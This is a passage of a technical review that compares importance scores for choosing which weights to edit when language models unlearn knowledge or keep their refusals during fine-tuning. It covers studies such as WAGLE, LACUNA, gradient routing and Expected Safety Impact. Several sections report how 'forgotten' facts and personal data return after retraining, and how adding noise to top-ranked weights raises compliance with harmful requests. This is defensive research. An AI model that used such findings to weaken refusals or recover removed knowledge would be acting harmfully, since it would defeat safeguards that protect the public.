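| CritMem, an existing search for memorising channels | 13.3 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| SalUn's gradient size | 8.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| New method | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Compared with random choice, choosing weights by score brought the network 5 to 6 percentage points closer to the target in each row, but it also lowered test accuracy by a further 0.7 to 1.6 points. The results therefore support the claim that editing high-scoring weights improves forgetting, but not that it does less harm. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude "beyond doubt" that the methods work because they pinpoint critical weights.

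The new method came 5.4 points closer to the target than SalUn's score did, but its random-mask counterpart was also 4.7 points closer than SalUn's. This suggests that most of the improvement came from selecting whole channels and spreading them differently over the layers, and that choosing better channels within each layer contributed much less.

The scores were also only partly specific to the forget set. In a similar test with 15 per cent of the weights, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues scored the channels on the whole training set instead. The edited network missed the accuracy target by 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 when they scored on the forget set. In a test of whether an attacker could tell that the forgotten images had been in the training data, it missed the target by 6.7 points, compared with 3.3. Much of the benefit seems to come from resetting weights that matter for the training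 data in general.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Habbati and colleagues. Resetting a weight erases its learned value, as deletion does, so the result depends more on which weights are chosen than it does with retraining. The studies also used different measures. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues examined the networks' answers, not their internal representations. Nobody seems to have tested resetting and retraining with the same masks and measures, which would show how much the type of edit and the choice of measure each contribute to the different results.

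### A score that weighs forgetting against retention

For language models, the case for choosing weights carefully rests partly on WAGLE. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, argue that a score should consider the retain set as well as the forget set. They start with the effect of changing one weight on the forget loss, then allow for the model readjusting to keep its retain loss low. With g_f and g_r for a weight's gradients on the forget and retain losses, the result is

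score = w × g_f − (1/γ) × g_r × g_f

The first term is the weight times its gradient, as in SNIP. The second estimates the effect of the readjustment, using a single number γ as the curvature of the retain loss at every weight. The method ranks the weights by the size of this score and retrains the highest-ranked ones.

The score depends heavily on the value of γ. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for removing dangerous knowledge and facts about invented authors, which multiplies the second term by a million and probably makes it dominate the score. They set it to 10⁴ for removing the text of the Harry Potter books and 10⁶ for removing toxic language, so the second term almost vanishes and the ranking is close to SNIP's. Results for one task are therefore weak evidence about the score used for another.

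The masks are also very large, as the method worked best when it retrained 80 to 95 per cent of the weights. It therefore mainly selects a small set to leave alone. Jia and colleagues compared it with random masks on only one of their four tasks, TOFU, in which a model must forget some of a set of invented authors. They do not say whether the random masks selected as many weights in each layer as WAGLE's did. The table gives averages over several measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

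| Objective | Forgetting: no mask / random / WAGLE | Abilities kept: no mask / random / WAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set | 0.516 / 0.495 / 0.535 | 0.812 / 0.809 / 0.813 |
| NPO: treat the forgotten answers as examples to avoid | 0.958 / 0.955 / 0.960 | 0.562 / 0.423 / 0.619 |
| Train the model to decline to answer | 0.723 / 0.719 / 0.742 | 0.889 / 0.877 / 0.894 |

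WAGLE beat the random mask throughout, but usually by a small margin. The exception is the second row, where the WAGLE model kept far more of its abilities. Forgetting was almost complete in all three models in that row, so some of the gap may reflect how much damage each one took from training that continued after it had forgotten.

The task closest to safety was removing knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 50 per cent after WAGLE, compared with 38 per cent after retraining all the weights using NPO, and WAGLE also removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge. This improvement is useful, but the task had no control that froze a random tenth of the model, which might have achieved some of it.

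### Random weights in language models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, repeated the comparison with a fairer measure of success. Most unlearning methods damage other abilities more as they forget more, so a comparison at one stopping point can favour whichever method happened to stop at a better point. They therefore mixed the weights of the original and edited models in 21 proportions, from no edit to the full edit, and measured forgetting and retention at each. They summarised the results by the area under the resulting curve and by the quality of forgetting at the point where the model has lost 5 per cent of its general usefulness. Higher is better for both, which for the second means closer to zero.

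The tests used the TOFU unlearning benchmark and two language models with about seven or eight billion weights each. The researchers ranked value vectors, which are rows of weights in a transformer layer that many researchers believe store facts. They then retrained the top 10 per cent by each score with NPO, an unlearning method.

| How the vectors were chosen | Llama 3.1: area | Llama 3.1: forgetting at 5% loss | OLMo 2: area | OLMo 2: forgetting at 5% loss |
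|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations, a score without gradients | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex, which compares forget and retain gradients | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Choosing vectors at random did best in every column, although its lead over WAGLE in the first column is within the variation between random seeds. The random sets had the same number of vectors as the others overall, but not necessarily in each layer. The scores may therefore have done worse because they favoured unhelpful layers, rather than because they picked the wrong vectors within each layer.

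WAGLE was designed for single weights, so scoring whole vectors might have put it at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues therefore reran it on Llama, retraining the top 80 per cent of single weights. WAGLE's area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights, and its forgetting at 5 per cent loss was −13.54, compared with −11.40. In two other reruns, one with fewer vectors and one with a different objective, WAGLE had a slightly larger area but still did worse on forgetting at 5 per cent loss. Its advantage in the original study did not carry over to newer models and a more careful comparison.

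### When the ranking is perfect

Poor results from existing scores leave open whether a perfect score would help. Lee and colleagues tested this by deciding in advance where the model would store the facts to be removed. They trained the model on the retain set only, then picked 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and taught it the remaining facts by changing only those vectors. They then tried to remove these facts by retraining either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

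Four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. The true location had the better average in nine and the wrong location in seven, about what would be expected by chance. No difference was close to statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.72). Unlike Habbati and colleagues, the researchers did not test for equivalence, and with five seeds they could have missed a small benefit.

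One possible objection is that these objectives make poor use of the right location because they act mainly through the model's answers. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama to reproduce, layer by layer, the internal outputs of the model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that the weights an edit must change are "not strictly determined". *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), which also uses facts with known locations, adds that the best weights to change depend on the unlearning objective.

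An inaccurate score cannot be to blame here, because the experiment supplied the correct location. The result contradicts the assumption that unlearning must act where the model stored the knowledge. However, the experiment is artificial, since ordinary training spreads each fact over whichever weights happen to change.

The success of edits to the wrong location should also worry anyone who wants to remove knowledge permanently. In those runs, the edits stopped the model from giving the answers but left the vectors that stored the facts unchanged. Reversing the edits would bring the facts back. Lee and colleagues did not report whether further training would also bring them back.

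### Neurons that suppress what the model knows

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this kind of concealment in models with three billion weights. They scored each neuron by its output times the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores suppress it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive scores should shrink. With most of the common methods they tried, the neurons that had supported the answer kept much of their influence, and the larger change was that other neurons suppressed the answer more strongly.

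The edited models were then retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, which were about celebrities, and tested on the rest. The accuracy score covered only facts that the edited model had got wrong, so it was zero before retraining.

| Method | Llama 3.2, after retraining (%) | Qwen 2.5, after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, all weights | 48 | 28 |
| KLUE: gradient difference on 10% of feed-forward neurons | 57 | 33 |
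| Gradient difference with a penalty on new suppression | 15 | 5 |

KLUE edits only the neurons that appear responsible for the knowledge, but the facts it removed came back at least as easily as when the edit changed all the weights. The penalty in the training objective helped much more. It discourages negative scores from growing, so training has to reduce the model's support for the answer instead.

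The percentages need careful reading because the forget set held only about 33 facts, and because each question offered three options, so a model that had merely started guessing would get about 33 per cent right. The study's finding that Llama recovered facts after training on ordinary instructions is therefore doubtful, since no method exceeded 33 per cent. The recovery after training on forgotten facts is more convincing for Llama, where two of the methods in the table scored well above that level.

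The results on TOFU support the main result, and guessing is not a problem there because the model writes its own answers. It is scored on how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduces. Retraining raised this score from 19 to 45 per cent for gradient difference and from 19 to 44 per cent for KLUE. With the penalty, the score rose less, from 18 to 32 per cent, but even that edit had evidently not erased everything.

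The training objective causes the problem in these cases. It rewards the model for making an answer unlikely, which the model can do equally well by suppressing the answer or forgetting it. Better importance scores before the edit would not prevent this, because the suppression develops during training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis also depends on a gradient score, so it could have the usual faults of such scores. The retraining tests don't use that score, so they are better evidence that the knowledge survived.

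### Knowledge that shares the same structure

An edit can also go wrong because the model uses the same internal structure for what it should forget and what it should keep. Researchers had long suspected that this entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but it is hard to test because topics and methods differ in more than entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model.

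Researchers trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In each model, they set aside a small part of every layer for biology. For a chosen share of the training steps, biology articles could change only this part, and the model processed some of the other articles with it switched off. The share ranged from none in one model to all in another. By three measures of the models' internal signals, a larger share separated biology more clearly from other topics, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 per cent.

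Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology using three standard methods, none of which chose weights by importance score. They compared the damage to other topics once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two methods, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error for different models overlapped.

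The extra damage here comes from the model. Entanglement may not be the only cause, because the special training could have changed other properties too, as Wybitul and colleagues point out. That training was designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights, so the models with better separation probably also stored that knowledge in fewer weights.

Weights that support both the unwanted knowledge and other abilities will tend to score highly on both forget and retain data, so computing scores on both datasets can reveal entanglement. However, the scores don't show how to change those weights without doing harm. Including them in the mask puts other abilities at risk, but leaving them out may leave the unwanted knowledge in place. Separating the two kinds of knowledge during training avoids some of this conflict, but only whoever trains the model can do this, and they must know in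 advance what it may later have to forget.

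## Whether knowing the right location makes an edit better

Lee and colleagues planted facts in chosen weights and found that editing those weights worked no better than editing others. Later experiments with planted knowledge have produced conflicting results, partly because they define success differently. Editing the right location may matter for removing knowledge even if it doesn't matter for changing the model's answer.

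### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Doubts about location arose first over edits that replace one fact with another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal signals.
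2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject, so that it loses the answer. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Copy the saved signals back into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The study tests whether knowing a location leads to a better edit. It locates signals with causal tracing, which measures the effects of interventions directly, whereas gradient scores such as attribution patching only estimate them. Causal tracing also locates signals in layers, not individual weights. The results therefore don't show that gradient scores find the wrong location.

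Hase and colleagues used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer, to make the model give a false answer. They then compared how well the edit worked at each layer with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally operates, and about zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

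These figures may make tracing look worse than it is, because ROME almost always worked. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible change, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, where success varied more. One goal, the closest to unlearning, was to erase a fact by making the correct answer less likely. In all these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. It was most useful when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

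Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact while answering, which may not be the best place to edit. But overriding a fact doesn't remove it, and the study measured only what the model answered straight after the edit, so it leaves open whether knowing the location helps to remove a fact.

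### The circularity problem

Testing whether location matters for removing knowledge requires knowing where that knowledge is, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. A researcher might check one score against another, for instance by comparing the weights that have the highest diagonal Fisher scores to those that attribution patching selects. If the lists agree, both methods may be right, or both may make the same mistake. Habbati and colleagues' Fisher and saliency masks, for example, agreed mainly because the two scores were nearly the same calculation.

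In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such checks circular because they measure only whether two methods agree. Editing the model isn't an independent check either. If an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact is stored.

Researchers can know where a model stores facts by choosing the location before the model learns them. Lee and colleagues did this for a single comparison. LACUNA, released in July 2026, provides models, data and true locations that anyone can use to test an unlearning method.

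### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues started from two OLMo language models, with one billion and seven billion weights, and trained them further on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They controlled where the details went as follows:

1. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the weights, with no overlap. The input layer, the last two layers and some minor components were not eligible.
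2. When the model trained on text about a person, they set every gradient to zero except those for that group's weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights.
3. They kept only people whose details the trained model could recite. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number), they chose 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, from different groups.

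The details to be forgotten were therefore spread over three groups, which together made up 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The researchers had also tried groups of 1 or 2 per cent each, but neither model memorised the details reliably.

To measure the precision of an unlearning method, they scored every weight by how much the method had changed it. They tried several versions of this score, such as the size of the change or how far it reversed the original learning, and reported the one that gave the method the highest precision. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores the location gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

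They tested three existing methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, retrains all the weights. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits layers that earlier work had identified by causal tracing. MemFlex compares gradients on the forget and retain sets and retrains the parts of the model where they differ. They also built OracleGrad for comparison, which is given the true location and changes only those weights, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model.

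| Method | Precision | Forgotten addresses still reproduced (% of tokens) | Retained addresses reproduced (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad's precision follows from its instructions, which allowed changes only inside the true location. The precision falls short of 1, probably because some weights inside the location didn't change.

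MemFlex's score of 0.500 is weak evidence about the quality of its gradients. MemFlex selects whole modules, but the true weights are scattered at random, so every module contains about the same share of them and any choice of modules would score about 0.5. SimNPO's result is more informative, because it could have changed the true weights more than their neighbours but hardly did. The study did not measure how precisely the diagonal Fisher score or weight times gradient would rank individual weights, which would be the most direct test of those scores.

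### Where the advantage held and where it disappeared

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained each edited model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised, asked it 200 times about each forgotten person, and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the least, SimNPO leaked more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large part of the forget set.

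The advantage disappeared for phone and licence numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. The two methods also tended to leak the same people's details. This suggests that some details are hard to remove by any method, although few people's details leaked in these comparisons.

Before the attack, too, OracleGrad removed more than MemFlex mainly for email addresses in the smaller model. In that model, MemFlex removed the other three kinds of detail at least as thoroughly. In the larger model, the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other on all four kinds. However, MemFlex did more harm to the details it was meant to keep. Models edited with it usually still ranked the right tokens first, but the average probability of a retained answer was never above about 34 per cent, compared with more than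 99 per cent for OracleGrad.

Along with the forgetting, SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points. OracleGrad lowered that model's score by at most 1.5 points.

The true location may not explain all of these results, because OracleGrad also had a different training objective from its rivals and could change far fewer weights than SimNPO. The study reports no run of the same objective on all the weights or on a random 15 per cent of them. A random mask might have protected general knowledge just as well, since it too would leave most of the model unchanged. The attack was also mild. It reused a procedure that trains only small additions to the last two layers, which lie outside the true location, so someone who retrained the whole model might recover more. LACUNA is good evidence that existing methods do not concentrate their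 changes on the weights that learned the data, but it is weaker evidence that concentrating changes there would make forgetting last.

### When the location is known but doesn't help

*Storage Is Not Strategy*, published two months after LACUNA, kept the training objective fixed and still found that knowing the location was of little use. The researchers taught invented facts to a Qwen model with seven billion weights by changing either some of the model's own weights or a set of LoRA matrices, the small add-ons also used in NLSR's search for safety regions. A score computed without knowledge of the editing results then distinguished the two cases with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the same kind of measure as LACUNA's precision.

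The researchers then tried to remove each of 36 facts through each route separately, using NPO with the same data, number of steps and approximate number of adjustable weights. They rated each result by the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities. The route that had stored the fact gave the better result in 17 cases, slightly fewer than the 18 expected by chance.

That figure is less surprising given that editing through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts had been stored through each route, as the study's matched pairs suggest, a LoRA edit that always won would match the storage route in exactly 18 cases, however accurate the score. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of editing tool can matter more than the location, but not whether the location would help someone choose between two equally effective places to edit.

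The study's own remedy is still a gradient score, but it estimates the effect of the planned edit, not the importance of a weight. Suppose one small step of unlearning would subtract η × **u** from a group of weights, where η is the step size. If **g** is the gradient of some loss for the same weights, the step changes that loss by about

−η × (**g** · **u**)

Calculating this product for several losses predicts how much the step would make the model forget, how much it would damage the retain set or other protected behaviour, and how much it would disturb unrelated text. The score is the predicted forgetting minus the larger of the two kinds of damage, divided by the predicted disturbance. The same data can give different masks for different objectives. On questions about invented authors, the masks for NPO and SimNPO had an overlap of only 0.14, so they shared about a quarter of their weights.

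On LACUNA's larger model, this score, combined with a late revision of the mask, gave better average results than three selected rivals under both objectives. With gradient difference, the objective that OracleGrad uses, five of eight rivals did better. The rivals' ranking also varied with the objective, and one fell from first of ten under NPO to eighth under SimNPO.

The comparison with random selection also depended on the test. Random groups of weights beat seven of nine existing scores under both objectives on the questions about invented authors, but came last or second to last on LACUNA. The scores' success on LACUNA cannot have come from finding the stored data, because the study selected whole columns of weights, and the weights that store LACUNA's data are spread almost evenly over the columns in the layers that contain them.

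### What would reconcile the two studies

LACUNA's clearest result in favour of editing the true location comes from measuring what knowledge returns after further training, whereas *Storage Is Not Strategy* and Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and damage at the end of the edit. The findings could both be right if edits at many locations can suppress an answer but only an edit at the true location can erase the knowledge behind it.

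Two experiments would test whether knowing the right location makes an edit better. One would repeat OracleGrad on LACUNA with random masks of the same size and compare the leaks. The other would retrain the 36 pairs of edited Qwen models on some of the forgotten facts and check whether the remaining facts returned less often when the edit had targeted the route that stored them. If editing the true location showed no advantage in either experiment, the lower leakage of email addresses would probably be due to OracleGrad's objective or the limited size of its edit. The results for phone and licence numbers already suggest that any advantage depends on the kind of data.

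### Looking up a fact and putting it into words

The right location can also depend on the purpose of the edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. Attribution patching and causal tracing both measure a part's effect on the final answer, so they may rank the second kind higher. Editing those parts could block one way of expressing the fact but leave the model able to express it in other ways.

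To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the signals in each layer of three language models with seven to nine billion weights. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between about layer 2 and layer 8, so they chose the feed-forward parts of those layers as the location. They then retrained only the chosen parts to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The locations in the table all had the same number of weights, except those in the last two rows.

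| Parts retrained | Basketball answers still correct, original wording (%) | Still correct, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

The edit guided by attribution patching, the only gradient score here, looked perfect until the wording changed. The whole-model edit did much better on the multiple-choice questions, so using this score was worse than not choosing a location. The advantage of editing the lookup layers over editing the whole model is less clear from this test, because both edits ended up below the 25 per cent that guessing among four sports would give.

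In a harder task, the team edited the models to assign a wrong sport to selected athletes. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other location. The team also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. However, editing random parts or the whole model worked about as well as editing the lookup layers in this test, so it is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for choosing a location by hand.

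The explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For one set of 16 facts, attribution patching selected 60 per cent of the feed-forward weights that put facts into words and 9 per cent of the lookup weights. Causal tracing selected 30 and 36 per cent, respectively. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for causal tracing and reused it for attribution patching and the randomly chosen parts, which may have put the latter two at a disadvantage.

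Another analysis of the finished model defined the lookup layers, so they are not ground truth in LACUNA's sense. The evidence for them is that edits there still worked when the questions changed. Hase and colleagues tested editing success mainly with the original prompt or close variants of it, and editing almost any layer succeeds on those prompts. A gradient score may do better if it measures the effect on an internal signal that carries the fact as well as on the final answer, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

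### Choosing the location during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can decide where some knowledge will go instead of searching for it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking selected gradients during training, so that certain examples change only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part later should remove what the model learned from those examples. LACUNA used the same idea to plant its personal data.

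The case for routing dangerous examples, rather than leaving them out of the training data, is that labels are never complete. Cloud and colleagues found that related examples without labels also tend to train the chosen part of the model, an effect they call absorption. Once that part has become useful for a topic, the model relies on it for other examples of the topic and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the internal signals, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

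Researchers tested removal on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed words from the forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering out the labelled ones did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. It also made the model worse on the other stories, and more so as the amount of routed data grew. When every forest story had a label, filtering gave the most durable removal.

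A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, routed 20 words related to virology to a chosen part of the model. Deleting that part at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on text about dangerous biology (by 1.69). After a little retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology documents, the loss was only 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text but still 0.18 above it on biology. The knowledge was therefore easier to separate than it first appeared, but it was far from completely removed.

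Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in two ways. They blocked the gradients of the weights themselves, because blocking only those of the signals had let some information through. They also switched the dedicated part off for some of the harmless examples so that the model learned to work without it, as in the training behind Wybitul and colleagues' study of entanglement.

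The researchers measured how much knowledge of Spanish leaked outside the part of the model meant to hold it. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled Spanish text contained 144 million tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

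These models also allow a rare check on gradient size, because the location is known. Shilov and colleagues computed gradients without blocking and divided them by the size of the weights. In the Spanish part, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text did, so gradient size reflected the location there. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, although the network had learned little from the unlabelled Spanish. They infer that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size. A score based on size alone could therefore give high values to weights that store almost nothing about a topic.

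In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then retrained it on a half-biology mixture and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model on biology. RMU, the comparison method in the first row, edits a finished model by corrupting its internal signals on the unwanted topic.

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps to recover it |
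|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Routing, then deleting the biology part | 350 |

Routing matched the stricter filter and kept more of the knowledge in neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. Its slightly weaker general performance may explain part of its durability. Its advantage over a less fully trained model from the weaker filter faded late in retraining.

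The Wikipedia experiment used a model that was tiny by current standards, and it measured only loss on encyclopaedia articles, so it did not test dangerous capabilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to five billion weights and gives each of several capabilities its own module, which the developer can switch on for some users and off for others. The method matched data filtering at removing a capability, and did far better when only part of the training data had labels. Neither routing nor filtering stops a user from putting the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this.

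## Freezing or repairing high-scoring weights to preserve safety

Only people who train a model from scratch can use gradient routing. Far more people fine-tune an existing model, and they need a way to teach it something new without losing its refusals. Importance scores might help them choose which weights to freeze during training or repair afterwards.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

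Fine-tuning can disturb the weights that refusals depend on because its loss usually measures only performance on the new task. The training examples also tend to be requests followed by helpful answers, so fine-tuning can make the model more compliant in general.

Qi and colleagues trained a random tenth of Llama 3 8B's weights on school-level maths problems. The share of harmful requests that the model fully carried out rose from 15.0 to 26.1 per cent on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, and from 30.5 to 47.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests.

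Developers can freeze the important weights, restrict how much they change, or restore them after training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which works on the training data instead, warns that freezing limits how well a model can adapt to its new task.

### Elastic weight consolidation with one wrong score

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to a model's weights but still allows them. The penalty for each weight is ½ × λ × F × d², where λ sets the overall strength, F is the weight's Fisher score, and d is how far the weight has moved. The penalty therefore protects important weights only as well as F identifies them.

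Suppose refusals depend equally on weights a and b. Moving either one by a distance d raises the refusal loss by ½ × 4 × d², so the correct score for both is 4. The new task's loss for each weight is ½ × (d − 1)², which is lowest when the weight moves by 1. With the penalty's strength λ set to 1, training stops at d = 1/(1 + F), where F is the score given to that weight, because the gradients of the penalty and the new task's loss cancel there.

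| Scores for a and b | Distance a moves | Distance b moves | Rise in refusal loss | Remaining new-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 4 and 0.04 (b underestimated) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 0.32 |
| 2.02 and 2.02 (same average, no ranking) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

When *b*'s score is a hundred times too low, *b* moves almost as far as it would with no penalty, and the damage to refusals is 12 times as large as with correct scores. If both scores were too low by the same factor, a larger λ would compensate. When only *b*'s score is wrong, multiplying λ by 100 protects *b* but almost stops *a* from changing.

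Uneven errors of this kind are plausible in safety work. Empirical Fisher scores shrink where a model is confident, and a model may refuse some kinds of request more confidently than others.

The third row shows why a uniform penalty is a necessary control. The uniform penalty uses no information about which weight matters, yet it does much less damage than the faulty ranking. A comparison with no penalty, such as van de Ven's on image networks, shows that limiting changes to weights helps, but not that the Fisher scores pick the right weights to limit. Sung and colleagues did use a random control, but they used their Fisher mask to choose which weights to train for a new task, not which to protect.

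### The Expected Safety Impact score

Qi and colleagues propose a score designed for safety and for training, which they call Expected Safety Impact:

score = |σ × ∂S/∂w|

S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's replies to harmful requests are safe. σ is a standard deviation used as a proxy for how far the weight is likely to move in training.

The score assumes a different step than gradient size and weight times gradient do. Qi and colleagues argue that the steps behind those two scores do not account for how the spread of weights varies across parts of a model. They also replace the usual loss, which measures how unlikely a particular refusal is, with a rating of what the model writes.

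The paper does not specify which group of weights σ describes. It must describe a group, because a single weight in a finished model has only one value. If the group is the weight's own grid, every weight in that grid has the same σ. The score then ranks weights within a grid exactly as gradient size does, and σ affects only how many weights each grid contributes to the mask. The scores would stay the same if a whole grid were multiplied by 10 and its partner divided by 10, because σ and the gradients would change by opposite factors. Rescaling neurons one at a time could still change the scores.

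Calculating the slope of S takes some work because a language model writes by picking one token at a time, and a pick has no slope. The method replaces each pick with a blend of all possible tokens:

blend = softmax((l + g)/τ)

Here l is the model's raw token scores, g is random noise, and softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. A low τ gives one token nearly the whole share, so the blend is close to picking a single token but still differentiable. A conversion table then matches tokens with the same spelling in the two models' vocabularies, so the judge can take the blend as input. The gradient runs back from the judge's rating, through the table and the blend, to the weights.

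### Adding noise to the top-ranked weights

Qi and colleagues tested their ranking by adding noise to the top-ranked weights, and compared it with four existing scores and with random choice. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model fully carried out after they added noise to 1 per cent of its weights. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

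| Ranking | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Random | 15.6 | 16.9 | 3.5 |
| Safety neurons, found by switching neurons off | 28.5 | 31.8 | 10.5 |
| Gradient size | 32.4 | 37.5 | 5.8 |
| Wanda | 36.8 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| Weight × gradient | 37.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| Expected Safety Impact | 59.1 | 56.3 | 24.2 |

A reply counted toward the figures only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harm scores, which requires fully carrying out the request. Noise that only made a model produce gibberish would therefore not have raised the figures. The choice of judge also made little difference. With a much smaller judge, the figure for Llama 3 8B was 59.3 instead of 59.1, and the two judges' figures differed by at most 2.7 points across seven models at this noise level.

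The score clearly finds weights that matter for safety, but it is uncertain why it outperforms the alternatives. It differs from gradient size by including both σ and the judge's rating, and the comparison changes both at once. Testing the judge's rating without σ would separate their effects. The random weights came from anywhere in the model, but the top-ranked weights were concentrated in the middle layers of ordinary models, especially in the attention grids that produce values, and in the late layers of mixtures of experts. A random mask matched by layer and grid type would show how much of the effect comes from the weights' location and how much from the specific weights chosen there.

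### Training the highest and the lowest scorers

Qi and colleagues then used the ranking for two kinds of edit. To make an unsafe model safer, they retrained the top 1 per cent of its weights on safe answers for 100 steps. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, this cut the HarmBench figure from 41.2 to 5.2 per cent, though the paper's text gives 9.1 instead of 5.2 for what seems to be the same experiment. Retraining a random 1 per cent of the weights gave 32.7 per cent, and retraining all of them gave 4.0. Retraining every weight also made the model worse at maths, while the targeted edit left it nearly as good as before.

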